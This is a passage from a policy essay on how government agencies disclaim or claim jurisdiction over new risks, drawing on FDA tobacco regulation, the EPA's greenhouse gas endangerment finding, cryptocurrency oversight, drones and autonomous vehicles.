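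Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticised earlier work for treating agencies' behaviour as fixed in this way. In his model, a political superior chooses how many agencies handle a task. The agencies, which may not share the superior's aims, choose their own policies or levels of effort. Once agencies can respond to each other, the value of a second one depends on what the first would have done alone. If the electricity regulator wants the barge approved regardless of the risk, a legislature that worries about fires gains from giving the Office a say. But bringing in the Office may give the regulator a reason to make less effort if it would have done a careful job by itself.

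Legislatures may also create overlap on purpose, and an overlap that looks like a drafting error may be useful. Ting's *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies* (2002) models a legislature that cannot see what agencies do and sees only imperfect signs of the results, so it uses the boundaries between agencies to control them. Foarta's *How Organizational Capacity Can Improve Electoral Accountability* (2022) argues that giving one policy to several agencies of differing capacity can help voters hold politicians to account. A review on the legal site Jotwell of work by the law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi mentions other models in which Congress benefits strategically from overlapping jurisdiction.

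Duplication causes problems even when every agency does its job. Xiong, Wang and colleagues, in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, found that redundant bureaucracy raised contractors' compliance costs in partnerships between government and business in China. In Carcelli's model, from *Bureaucratic Structure and Compliance with International Agreements*, having several separate bureaucracies can weaken a state's compliance with an agreement because some officials escape the pressure to comply.

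Landau's argument is strongest when every body has a duty to do the work, has the money to do it, and tends to make different mistakes from the others. For example, if a law required the coastguard as well as the Office to inspect chemical tankers, the coastguard would probably catch some faults that the Office misses. Buzbee's and Diekmann's accounts apply when bodies are allowed but not required to act, and acting would be a burden, as with the barge. Camacho and Glicksman point out that an arrangement that suits one function may not suit another, so a government can use both ideas on the same risk. It could fund two laboratories to study battery fires independently and still make a single regulator responsible for deciding whether the barge may stay.

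## How an agency rules a risk outside its jurisdiction

The director of the Harbour Safety Office could disclaim jurisdiction over the battery barge by publishing a regulation, phoning the company, or never answering its letter. The barge goes without an inspector in each case, but her choice affects who can take her to court and how much work a later director would need to do to change the Office's position. Suppose the Office worked under American law, which produced the two best-known cases.

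### From a formal rule to silence

The most formal way for an agency to disclaim a risk is to issue a rule. The agency publishes a draft, invites comments and then issues a final text with its legal reasoning. Anyone whom the rule injures can usually sue, though often only in one court and before a deadline. To reverse the rule, the agency must issue another one. *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages & White Lion Investments, L.L.C*, Hall's analysis of a 2025 Supreme Court decision on vaping products, explains that courts then expect the agency to show that it knows it is changing its position and to give good reasons, which need not be better than the old ones. The agency must also consider whether people have come to rely on the old policy. An agency's chief lawyer can instead conclude in a legal memorandum that the risk is outside the agency's jurisdiction. This takes far less work, but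 the next chief lawyer can withdraw the memorandum just as easily.

An agency can also disclaim a risk by denying a petition. Anyone may ask a federal agency to make a rule. If residents asked the Office for a rule on floating batteries and the director refused for lack of jurisdiction, the residents would have a signed decision to challenge in court. They would still have to show that the refusal injured them, and judges review such refusals leniently. A later director could grant a new petition, although she would then have to write the rule.

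A definition can exclude a product that its writers never considered. The Office's 1988 manual excludes the barge because it defines cargo as goods in transit. Few people are well placed to challenge the exclusion. The electricity company benefits from it, and residents would struggle to show that a word in a staff manual harms them. Courts have also given agencies a lot of room to define terms. O'Reilly (2008), in *Losing Deference in the FDA's Second Century*, describes a 1973 case in which the Supreme Court left the FDA almost free to decide what counted as a "new drug", and therefore what it controlled. The director can change a definition in the manual herself, but changing one in a regulation takes another regulation, and changing one in a statute takes the legislature.

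Staff statements include letters, speeches and web pages. Courts usually decline to review them because they bind nobody, and an agency can replace one letter with another. The vaping case shows how little such statements commit an agency. After 2016, FDA staff issued guidance and gave talks about the evidence that vaping companies should submit. In 2021 the agency rejected their applications, and the companies complained that it had changed its requirements midway. The Supreme Court found no change of position on three of their four points, because the agency had been "feeling its way towards a final stance", and the FDA conceded that it had changed its position on the fourth.

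An agency's silence is the hardest response to challenge in court, because there is no decision to attack. Even an open refusal to enforce the law is fairly safe. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death asked the FDA to act against states that were using drugs for lethal injections, a use the agency had never approved. The FDA declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts should generally not review such decisions. However, it left open whether courts could review a refusal based only on an agency's belief that it lacked jurisdiction. An official who wants to avoid judicial review is therefore safer citing other priorities than claiming a lack of jurisdiction.

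The main exception is a specific legal duty, which a court can order an agency to carry out. According to Law360's *DC Circ. To Decide If EPA Needs Stricter Incineration Rules*, two environmental groups say that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has refused for 25 years to set standards that the law requires for some incinerators. A federal appeals court will decide whether they are right. An agency that has stayed silent needs no legal work to reverse course, since it can simply start acting.

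Silence protects an official in court but may not protect her from blame. If the director says nothing and the barge burns, she has no earlier announcement to point to. A rule would give her excellent evidence that she was never responsible for the risk, but it would also give residents something to sue over. A letter is a good compromise, since the local newspaper can print it and a judge probably won't review it. If officials mainly want to avoid blame, we should expect them to prefer letters and speeches to rules.

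### Tobacco and the FDA

The law the FDA enforces defines drugs to include articles, other than food, intended to affect the structure or any function of the body. Nicotine affects the body, so the argument over whether cigarettes counted as drugs was about what their makers intended.

Hall recounts that before the 1990s the FDA declined to regulate cigarettes unless they were sold with health claims, saying that Congress had not given it jurisdiction. In the 1950s the government seized a brand advertised as a slimming aid, because the advertising showed that the maker intended the product to affect the body. On this reading, the law did not cover cigarettes sold simply for pleasure. In 1977 the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health petitioned the FDA to regulate cigarettes more widely. The agency refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 1980. Congress meanwhile passed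 tobacco laws that required warning labels and scientific reports but left cigarettes on sale.

The FDA reversed its position in 1996. It said new evidence, including companies' own documents, showed that manufacturers knew nicotine was addictive and designed cigarettes to deliver it. The agency reasoned that manufacturers therefore intended to affect the body, regardless of what their advertisements said. It classified nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it, and issued a rule to restrict sales and advertising to young people.

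Tobacco companies sued, and in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) the Supreme Court rejected the FDA's claim of jurisdiction over tobacco by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the FDA may allow a device on the market only if it is safe and effective. Because the agency had found cigarettes to be dangerous, it would have had to ban them, which the majority thought Congress plainly did not want. The majority added that Congress had passed its tobacco laws while the FDA was repeatedly saying that it had no jurisdiction, and had therefore built its own policy on the agency's position. The dissenters replied that the law's definition of a drug literally covered nicotine, and that the law existed to protect public health.

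The FDA's old disclaimers of jurisdiction had become evidence against it. An agency can usually withdraw a staff statement by issuing another, but this is much harder once a legislature has spent decades passing laws that rely on the statement. The Harbour Safety Office could lose power over the barge in the same way. If the director said for twenty years that moored batteries were not cargo, and the legislature passed a battery law on that assumption, a court might hold her successor to that position.

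Congress gave the FDA explicit jurisdiction over tobacco in 2009, thirteen years after the agency had claimed it. The new law also let the FDA regulate tobacco without having to ban it as unsafe. A company that wants to sell a new tobacco product must show that doing so would be "appropriate for the protection of public health", which doesn't require the product to be safe. In 2016 the FDA extended its jurisdiction to e-cigarettes by classifying them as tobacco products under the law's definition.

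### Greenhouse gases and the EPA

The Clean Air Act requires the head of the EPA to set standards for pollutants from new vehicles if he judges that they contribute to "air pollution which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The EPA calls this judgment an endangerment finding. Once the agency makes one, it must regulate, so a dispute about the finding is also a dispute about whether the agency is responsible for the risk.

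The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) traces the dispute to a 1998 memorandum in which the EPA's chief lawyer said that carbon dioxide was within its authority. The following year, 19 organisations petitioned the agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. The EPA took nearly four years to answer, then denied the petition in August 2003, relying on a new memorandum that reached the opposite conclusion. The agency added that regulating would be unwise even if it had the power.

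Massachusetts, 11 other states and several other petitioners sued the EPA. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act and that the EPA has authority to regulate them. The Court also rejected the EPA's second reason for not regulating, because it relied on policy concerns that had nothing to do with the statute. The agency could decline to act only if it found no endangerment or reasonably explained why it could not decide. Because the EPA had put its disclaimer in a decision that others could challenge, the Court was able to rule that the agency had the power it had disowned, which left it much less free not to use that power.

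The EPA issued its endangerment finding in December 2009, ten years after the petition. It estimated that American motor vehicles produced about 23 per cent of the country's greenhouse gas emissions in 2005 and about 4 per cent of the world's. Emission standards for cars followed in 2010 and for heavier vehicles in 2011.

President Trump ordered a review of the finding on his first day back in office in January 2025. The proposal that followed drew more than 570,000 public comments, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The final rule appeared in February 2026, so reversing a formal finding took about thirteen months even with the president's support.

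EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) gives three main reasons. The first is that "air pollution" in the vehicle section is best read as pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, whereas climate change is a global problem. The second is that a programme of this size needs clear approval from Congress. The third is that regulating vehicles is futile, because eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would change global temperature and sea level by less than the margin of error in measuring them.

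The proposal had also disputed the science of climate change. According to Mondaq's *EPA's Rescission Of GHG Endangerment Finding Sets Up A High‑Stakes Legal Fight*, the EPA dropped those arguments from the final rule and said that an agency without authority did not need to settle them. Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA's Endangerment Finding Repeal* objects that the final rule still depends on disputed science, which the EPA now presents as statutory interpretation to escape the usual demands for evidence. The objection is strongest against the futility argument, since estimating the effect of vehicle emissions on temperature requires climate models, and weaker against the claim about what "air pollution" means.

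Some people who share the EPA's view of the statute still expect the agency to lose. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026) is by someone who once drafted a brief arguing that the Act does not authorise regulation to address climate change. He says the Supreme Court decided otherwise in 2007, and that any error is for Congress to correct.

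The litigation is at an early stage. Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* lists eight petitions against the rule in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia. The petitioners include health and environmental groups, a trade union, a business association and Native American tribes. Massachusetts filed one petition with 24 other states and territories, the District of Columbia and 12 local governments. In April, several petitioners asked the court to delay the main arguments until the EPA had answered their requests to reconsider the rule, because they wanted a chance to comment on its climate modelling. According to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), from the climate-sceptic blog Watts Up With That?, the court had not set a timetable for those arguments by mid-August.

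A group of young people had separately asked the court to suspend the rule during the case, arguing that it violated their constitutional and religious rights. A panel of judges refused on 5 October, according to *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (Lotshaw, 2026). The repeal therefore remains in effect, and the court has not yet decided whether it is lawful.

### How the courts shape the choice

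Both cases involve what lawyers now call the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic and political importance. The tobacco ruling was an early example, and the Supreme Court named the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Companies can use the doctrine to challenge an agency that claims a power, but it doesn't help people who want an agency to use one. This makes it riskier for an agency to read its powers broadly, but not to read them narrowly.

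The limits on judicial review of inaction also encourage a narrow reading of the statute. If the director orders the barge out of the harbour, the electricity company can show an obvious injury and has the money for lawyers. If she does nothing, residents may not have a case until there is a fire. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise her to read the statute narrowly even if nobody would blame her, which makes it harder to attribute a narrow reading to blame avoidance.

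In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to find the best reading of an ambiguous statute themselves. For the previous forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, they had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation. An agency could often read the same words broadly under one president and narrowly under the next, and win in court both times.

An agency that disclaims a risk therefore loses deference too, and a challenger can now argue that the broad reading is the better one. But if the court agrees with the disclaimer, the result may last much longer than before. If the EPA had repealed its finding on scientific grounds, a later administration could have made a new finding based on newer evidence. If the courts hold that the vehicle section gives no power over climate change, a later administration will have to persuade Congress to change the law.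 An official who wants to be permanently rid of a risk therefore now gains more from a winning legal argument than from a factual one.

The Supreme Court had already interpreted this section, which is a difficulty for the EPA. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority in *Loper Bright* that the decision did not call earlier interpretations of statutes into question. A new technology has no such earlier ruling, so the first court to consider it could settle the matter for decades.

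### Telling avoidance from a real legal limit

A director who says "the law does not let me" may be right. Three questions help show whether the law was what stopped her.

- Did the agency ask for the missing power? An official who worries about a danger and lacks authority has reason to tell the legislature. Her silence is only weak evidence of avoidance, because ministers may control what she can ask for.
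- Did it read similar words broadly elsewhere? If the Office treats empty fuel drums in a warehouse as cargo, "goods in transit" looks like an excuse.
- Did its reading change while the statute stayed the same? A change that follows a scandal suggests a concern with blame. One that follows an election suggests political direction, which is a different motive.

The FDA's long refusal to regulate cigarettes does fairly well on this test. The agency read its powers over medicines broadly, as O'Reilly shows, but it had a consistent reason for treating cigarettes differently, since it acted only when sellers made health claims. It kept this position under presidents of both parties, and the Supreme Court eventually agreed with it. The Court's agreement doesn't prove that officials adopted the narrow reading for legal reasons, but they did have a real legal problem.

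The other evidence about the FDA is mixed. Its change of position followed a 1994 hearing at which seven tobacco executives told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The agency had new evidence by 1996, but public anger had also made the companies an easier target. David Kessler, the commissioner who led the change, had asked Congress for direction in 1994. In 2007, when Congress was considering a bill to give the FDA authority over tobacco, a later commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, expressed reservations. He worried that people would think cigarettes were safe if the FDA approved them. His concern for public health may have been sincere, but Carpenter's account of an agency protecting its reputation would also predict his reservations. A lack of legal authority cannot explain them, because the bill would have provided that authority.

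The EPA does worse, mainly on the third question. Its position has changed with the party of the president, as the table shows.

| Year | President | EPA's position | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Clinton | Carbon dioxide is within its authority | Legal memorandum |
| 2003 | George W. Bush | It has no authority to regulate greenhouse gases for their effect on climate | New memorandum and denial of a petition |
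| 2009 | Obama | Greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger the public | Endangerment finding |
| 2026 | Trump | The vehicle section gives it no authority over climate change | Rule |

The EPA changed its position in 2009 partly because, after the Supreme Court's 2007 ruling, it could no longer say that it lacked authority. Nothing comparable forced the change in 2026, although the EPA says *West Virginia* and *Loper Bright* justified it.

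The Congressional Research Service notes that several sections of the Act contain similarly worded endangerment clauses, and that the EPA made a separate finding about greenhouse gases from aircraft in 2016. Davis Polk observes that the 2026 rule did not repeal the limits on power plants or on methane from oil and gas sites. The agency was therefore disclaiming authority over climate change under one part of the Act while its rules under other parts still addressed it. It has since repealed the limits on power plants too, which makes its position more consistent. *Blue States Fight EPA Rollback Of Power Plant Climate Rules* (Setty, 2026) reports that a coalition led by New York challenged that repeal on 1 October.

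The administration also does not seem to want the missing power. PBS's *Groups sue Trump's EPA over repeal of rule that supported climate protections* quotes Trump calling the repeal "the single largest deregulatory action in American history, by far", a boast he would be unlikely to make if he regretted a gap in the law.

The boast is also evidence against blame avoidance as the explanation. Officials who fear blame should want little attention, but this administration chose the most public and most easily challenged form of disclaimer, claiming credit with voters and businesses who disliked the standards. So the EPA fails the test, most likely because of political preference. Neither case closely resembles the barge, because smoking kills people every day and climate change causes harm gradually, whereas the theory is about dangers that will probably not materialise during an official's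 term.

### The case for keeping to the statute

In a democracy, an agency may be right to disclaim jurisdiction even when doing so serves its own interests. Voters can remove legislators but not the director of the Harbour Safety Office. If she could regulate anything she considered dangerous, the list of powers in her statute would mean little. The EPA makes this argument in its 2026 rule, quoting the Supreme Court's statement that agencies "have only those powers given to them by Congress". The *Brief of Senators Ted Cruz and Cynthia Lummis as Amici Curiae* supports the EPA in court.

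The history of climate legislation gives the argument some support. Congress passed several laws on climate research between 1978 and 1992, and none of them told an agency to limit emissions. Legislators knew about the problem and could have ordered regulation. But members of Congress have also introduced resolutions to overturn the 2009 finding, and those did not become law either, so a legislature's inaction is poor evidence of what it wants.

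Following the statute can also require an agency to act. Congress defined an air pollutant to include "any physical, chemical, biological, radioactive" substance that enters the air, and it told the EPA to consider dangers the agency could reasonably anticipate. Legislators often choose broad words because they cannot foresee every danger. An agency that reads those words narrowly overrides the legislature as much as one that stretches narrow words, but it is less likely to be sued.

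The democratic argument is a reason for an official to stay within her legal powers, but it doesn't justify keeping quiet about the gap. The director can decide that a moored battery is not cargo and still write to the minister that nobody is checking the barge's cooling system. She needs no new legal power to send that letter, though it would be awkward for her after a fire because it would prove she had known the system was unchecked.

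## When agencies claim a technology and when they refuse it: cryptocurrency, drones and autonomous vehicles

Agencies also fight to gain jurisdiction. The economist Ernesto Reuben and his co-authors describe turf wars as one of the most commonly recognised faults of organisations. These wars would not start if every official avoided responsibility like a director who wants nothing to do with a battery barge. A theory of narrow mandates therefore has to explain which risks agencies will want and which they will refuse.

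### Budgets, autonomy and reputation

The simplest theory predicts that agencies will want authority over almost all new technologies. In 1971 the economist William Niskanen proposed that agency heads try to maximise their budgets, because pay, staff and influence tend to grow with the budget. An agency knows what its work costs and the legislature doesn't, so the agency can offer a single package that the legislature must accept or reject as a whole.

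Suppose the Harbour Safety Office's first inspection each year is worth 100 units to the legislature, each further one is worth one unit less, and every inspection costs 60 units. The legislature would ideally stop at about 40 inspections, when the next one is worth only what it costs. But the Office offers it a choice between 80 inspections and none. Eighty inspections are worth about 4,800 units and cost 4,800, so the legislature loses nothing by agreeing, and the Office carries out twice as many inspections as it should.

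On this theory the director should welcome the barge, because it would justify a thirty-first inspector. But she can't keep the money herself, and a minister may give her the task without any money. Niskanen later put more weight on the money an agency has left after doing what the legislature expects, and a new task that uses up all its funding adds nothing to this surplus.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency heads want autonomy more than money. In his account, they look for work that nobody else does and fight organisations that try to take it from them. They also "avoid taking on new tasks that differ significantly" from the agency's central mission (quoted in Busuioc, *Friend or Foe?*, 2016). J. Edgar Hoover, for example, long kept the FBI out of drug investigations, partly because he feared that dealers would bribe his agents.

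In Carpenter's theory of reputation, whether an agency claims or refuses a technology depends on its audiences. He defines reputation as the beliefs these audiences hold about what that agency in particular can and should do. Maor, in *Taking Stock*, divides it into four parts: whether the agency gets results, protects the people it serves, has the necessary skills and follows accepted rules. An agency can damage one part while protecting another. For example, a director who admits that her chemists don't understand batteries may look honest about their skills but negligent toward the town.

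The theories predict different decisions about the barge. Under Niskanen's theory, the director accepts it if it comes with spare money. Under Wilson's, she refuses it because batteries are far from her usual work and four other bodies have a stake in them. Under Carpenter's, she might refuse it this year but accept it next year if the local newspaper starts asking why a port safety office is ignoring a hazard in the port.

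### Evidence from medicine, policing and banking

Maor (2010), in *Organizational reputation and jurisdictional claims*, asked when a regulator announces that it already has authority over a new technology. He predicted that it would do so when its reputation was at stake. He expected this to happen when new information emerged about how serious the harm could be, or when a rival regulator either tried to formalise its own authority or failed to do so although the law required it. He traced the events that led the FDA to claim authority over gene therapy, complex diagnostic tests developed by laboratories, human tissue transplants and human cloning, and concluded that they supported his prediction.

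The FDA claimed authority over human cloning in January 1998, shortly after the physicist Richard Seed announced that he planned to clone people. Kamenetsky's *Who controls clones?* reports that experts told the President's Council on Bioethics that this authority was murky and might not survive in court. The council's chairman, Leon Kass, worried that the country might have no institution to deal with such matters. An agency can therefore stretch its mandate as well as shrink it, even to cover a technology that would bring heavy blame if something went wrong.

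All four of Maor's cases ended in a claim, so they can't show how often an agency faces the same pressures and still refuses. His first trigger, bad news about a danger, is also hard to explain with a simple theory of blame avoidance, because such news should deter an official who can still call the danger somebody else's job. The trigger fits the theory if the news makes that excuse harder to believe. Before anyone had heard of Seed, the FDA could have said nothing about cloning with little risk to its reputation.

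Busuioc compared two European Union agencies that depend on help from national forces. Europol, founded in 1995, collects and analyses information about serious crime, while Frontex, founded in 2004, coordinates joint operations at the EU's external borders. Both deal with matters that governments guard closely, so she expected them to meet resistance. She used documents, earlier research and 21 interviews, including interviews with five current or former directors and deputy directors.

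National police forces were reluctant to cooperate with Europol, but national border forces mostly cooperated with Frontex. Busuioc attributes the difference to how each force earns its reputation. Police officers gain credit by solving cases at home, and they might lose that credit if Europol used their information to solve a case first. "Who is the hero in law enforcement? It's the guy who solves the case," one interviewee told her. A 2008 House of Lords report suggested that as much as 80 per cent of the information passing between countries' liaison offices at Europol bypassed its formal systems.

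Border forces had more to gain from cooperating. Inside Europe's passport-free area, people who cross a poorly guarded border in Greece may later claim asylum in Sweden, so the Swedish authorities benefit from an operation in Greece. Frontex also left each national force in charge of its own border. When policymakers considered changes that would have made Frontex more of a competitor, Busuioc saw border forces become protective too. This makes it less likely that police and border forces behaved differently simply because they are different professions.

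Busuioc's interviews also include an example of refusal, in which national investigators avoided knowledge that would create work. One Europol interviewee said that they sometimes withheld information from Europol because the agency might find leads in other countries and make the case too difficult. However, many of her interviewees worked for the EU agencies, which had reason to blame the national forces for poor results.

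Reuben and his co-authors model a similar choice, in which one person decides whether to share a project with others who could help complete it but would also compete for the reward. In the model, cooperation does not steadily rise or fall as the reward grows, and a laboratory experiment confirmed the main predictions. Turf battles may also have causes other than reputation. Foley (2016), in *Why Inter-Agency Operations*, attributes American security agencies' trouble with joint counterterrorism work to divided institutions and informal routines, and criticises accounts that rely on bureaucratic politics.

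The third study, *Organizational reputation, regulatory talk, and strategic silence* (Maor, Gilad and Bloom, 2013), coded how Israel's banking regulator reacted to public opinions about its work between 1998 and mid-2009. The regulator tended to stay silent about subjects on which it had a strong reputation and subjects outside its distinct jurisdiction. It answered opinions about its core work where its reputation was weak or still developing. Its silence about outside matters is consistent with a fear that any answer would make people associate it with the problem.

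Gilad, Maor and Ben-Nun Bloom's *Organizational reputation, the content of public allegations, and regulatory communication*, a follow-up covering 1996 to 2012, found that the same regulator usually denied that it regulated too much. When critics accused it of regulating too little, it was more willing to admit a problem but mostly blamed others. Hood and colleagues expected politicians to deny responsibility in this way, and this regulator did so even though it faced no elections.

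Each paper studies one regulator in one country. Central banks may do the reverse. In *Noisy Politics, Quiet Technocrats*, Braun and Düsterhöft set out to test the theory that central banks stay silent during public disputes over their core work. Maor also warns that an agency may keep quiet because politicians have told it to.

Criticism can also make an agency act faster. In *The Effect of Salient Reputational Threats on the Pace of FDA Enforcement*, Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2013) studied how long two FDA divisions took to decide on warning letters to companies. Nearly all the criticism accused the divisions of enforcing too little, and they decided more slowly as press coverage of the agency's consumer protection work became more positive. The FDA could not plausibly disown these cases, so it responded to the threat to its reputation by working faster.

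### Cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrencies are digital tokens that people trade using a shared electronic ledger instead of a bank's records. Two US regulators have an obvious interest in them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares, bonds and other securities. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures and similar contracts, and can also pursue fraud in the markets for the underlying commodities.

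Whether a token is a security usually depends on a test from *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.*, a 1946 Supreme Court case about the sale of orange groves. Under the test, buyers have an "investment contract", a kind of security, if they put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. The test leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

The CFTC and the SEC both read their mandates broadly at first. The CFTC declared bitcoin a commodity in an enforcement case in September 2015. In July 2017 the SEC concluded that tokens sold by The DAO, an investment fund run by software, were securities. Morrison Foerster's *SEC's Corporation Finance Staff says the offer and sale of "Meme Coins"* (2025) describes Jay Clayton and Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC under presidents of different parties, as both taking the broad position that securities law covered most if not all interchangeable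 digital assets.

The SEC's and CFTC's claims came into conflict in 2023, after the exchange FTX collapsed and left its customers short about $8 billion. In February Gensler told an interviewer that everything except bitcoin fell under the SEC's jurisdiction. In March the CFTC sued the exchange Binance and called ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, a commodity. The CFTC's chairman was also asking Congress for power to regulate ordinary cryptocurrency trading. Maor's two triggers, a visible disaster and a rival agency claiming the same jurisdiction, were both present.

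The SEC still would not write special rules for the industry. Coinbase, another exchange, petitioned for some in July 2022, and the SEC refused in December 2023, while it was suing Coinbase for breaking existing ones. In January 2025 a federal appeals court ordered the SEC to explain its refusal better. The SEC could take credit for protecting investors when it sued an exchange, but if it had written rules, it could have been blamed when an exchange followed them and then failed. That may have influenced the decision, though the SEC said existing law was adequate.

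The SEC's position changed after Donald Trump returned to office. On 27 February 2025, staff in one of its divisions announced that most "meme coins" were not securities. These tokens are inspired by internet jokes or current events, and people buy them mainly for fun or speculation. According to *SEC Staff Clarifies That Meme Coins Are Not Securities* (Cieplak, Fallon and colleagues, 2025), the staff reasoned that the coins carry no right to a business's income and that buyers cannot reasonably expect profits from the promoters' management. The staff warned that "neither meme coin purchasers nor holders are protected by the federal securities laws". During 2025 they issued similar statements about some stablecoins, whose issuers promise to keep each token worth one dollar, and about some ways of earning tokens by helping to run a ledger.

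This disclaimer committed the SEC to little. According to a footnote in the *Staff Statement on Meme Coins*, the statement has no legal force and the commission neither approved nor disapproved its content. The staff left fraud to "other federal or state agencies" without naming any. Cieplak and colleagues thought that the CFTC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or individual states might step in, but the CFTC had not yet said whether meme coins were commodities. New York's financial regulator was already watching the coins and the platforms that traded them.

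Hester Peirce, the commissioner who led the SEC's work on cryptocurrency, told Axios that the staff ruled out actions on meme coins partly because the agency had a lot of work to do (*Why the SEC staff ruled out actions on meme coins*, 2025). Three days before the staff's statement, the acting chairman, Mark Uyeda, had said he wanted the SEC to return to a "narrow mission". Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw objected that the staff's description of meme coins fitted nearly all crypto assets and that promoters' efforts did drive buyers' hopes of profit. Cieplak and colleagues reply that the description does not fit bitcoin or ether.

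Political direction explains the timing of the SEC staff statement better than fear of blame does. The statement came after a change of president but no change in the law. In January, Trump had issued an order favourable to digital assets and launched his own meme coin, and the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase on the same day as the statement. Blame avoidance could still explain why the staff warned buyers so plainly that they had no protection.

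The SEC has also kept the parts of the market closest to its traditional work. In September 2026 it allowed limited trading in tokens that represent company shares, under five-year exemptions. The limits include caps on the number of shares involved and on how much of each can trade, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Clarity Act* (2026).

Congress has settled only part of the dispute. The GENIUS Act, a law of July 2025, regulates stablecoins. The broader Clarity Act would divide the remaining work between the SEC and the CFTC. The House passed it by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025 (MeriTalk, *House Democrats See Path to Reviving CLARITY Act in 2027*, 2026). A Senate vote to begin debate failed by 49 to 50 on 15 September 2026; it needed 60 votes in favor. Senators disagreed mainly about officials who own cryptocurrency and about whether stablecoin companies may pay rewards to holders. By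 November, Congress had still not passed a new law defining the two agencies' jurisdictions (Lemmers, *SEC's 'Innovation Exemption' Isn't A Substitute For Legislation*, 2026).

Both agencies say they will act even though the Clarity Act failed. SEC chairman Paul Atkins promised right after the failure to use his existing powers with or without legislation, according to *Krypto-Gesetz CLARITY Act gescheitert*, an article on the German site finanzen.net. He had said in August that only a statute could make rules last. In The Block's *Hill, Moreno blame delays for missed Clarity Act window* (2026), Senator Bernie Moreno estimates that agency rules could achieve 80 per cent of what the bill would, while Representative French Hill replies that such rules are open to lawsuits and not a permanent fix. Democrats won both chambers in November, and two of their House members hope to revive the bill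 in 2027.

World Liberty Financial, a company backed by the Trump family, issued a stablecoin that fell below its promised value of one dollar. The Block's *'Our focus right now is with the regulators,' Ripple's Alderoty says* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for an investigation on 2 December and said that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, should revoke the company's conditional bank charter. The office had granted the charter, so critics looking for someone to hold responsible had a decision to attack. But Warren's demand doesn't prove that she blamed the office for the stablecoin's fall, since it was also the body that could revoke the charter.

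### Drones

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has claimed authority over drones as aircraft but refused to regulate what they film. In 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a small foam drone around the University of Virginia to make a promotional video, and the FAA sought a $10,000 fine for reckless flying. A judge dismissed the case in March 2014 because he thought the rules did not cover model aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board reversed him that November, and Pirker later settled for $1,100. In 2015 the FAA also required hobbyists to register their drones. A court struck down the requirement in 2017, and Congress restored it the same year.

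But the FAA declined to regulate drone privacy. Congress told the agency in 2012 to plan for drones to share the skies with other aircraft. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, then petitioned it for privacy rules, with the support of more than 100 organisations and experts. The FAA took until November 2014 to reject the petition, saying privacy was not an immediate safety concern. When it proposed rules for small commercial drones three months later, it said privacy was outside their scope.

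EPIC sued twice and never got a ruling on whether the FAA had to act. In 2016 a federal appeals court dismissed the first case because EPIC had missed the deadline to challenge the FAA's refusal, and the rules it also challenged were still only proposed. The FAA's final rules, issued that June, covered matters such as altitude and speed, and the agency said it had never regulated cameras to protect privacy. EPIC challenged those rules too, and in 2018 the court held that EPIC had not shown that the rules injured it or its members.

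The FAA had a reasonable argument for leaving drone privacy to others, because it employs engineers and pilots and had never been asked to regulate photography by aeroplane passengers. In 2015 President Obama gave the question to a branch of the Commerce Department, which brought companies and campaigners together to write voluntary guidelines. In 2018 Congress let the FTC act against commercial drone operators that break their own privacy policies, but this gives the FTC little power over operators that have no policy.

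Responsibility for stopping a dangerous drone is harder to divide. Drones legally count as aircraft, so shooting one down may be a federal crime. Jamming its radio signal can break communications law. The FAA controls the airspace but does not act as its police force. Congress gave the Defense and Energy Departments power to disable drones near some of their sites in 2016, and gave similar power to the Justice and Homeland Security Departments in 2018. Local police, who would usually arrive first, had no such power.

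In late 2024, thousands of people in New Jersey reported mysterious drones at night. Mayors demanded answers, but the state police could only watch the objects because they had no authority to bring one down. The FBI, the FAA and two federal departments said jointly that the sightings were a mixture of lawful drones, ordinary aircraft and stars. In December 2025, Congress allowed trained state and local officers to disable threatening drones.

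The 2018 law is evidence against a simple version of blame avoidance. A drone attack on a stadium is unlikely and would bring terrible blame, yet officials from both departments had asked Congress for the power to prevent one. The law gave them that power but no general duty to protect every stadium. Two years later, Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department still had little ability to use the power.

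### Autonomous vehicles

In the United States, the federal government has traditionally regulated cars, and the states have regulated drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA can order recalls if it finds a defect. States test and license drivers and write traffic laws. When software does the driving, somebody has to decide whether its driving ability falls under NHTSA's authority over vehicles or the states' authority over drivers.

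NHTSA claimed some authority over self-driving software in February 2016, when it told Google that it would treat a self-driving system as the driver under some federal standards, but it did not create a driving test for software. Its guidance that September was voluntary, and a bill to set up a national system passed the House in 2017 but never passed the Senate. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated systems, which gave it information without making it responsible for approving those systems.

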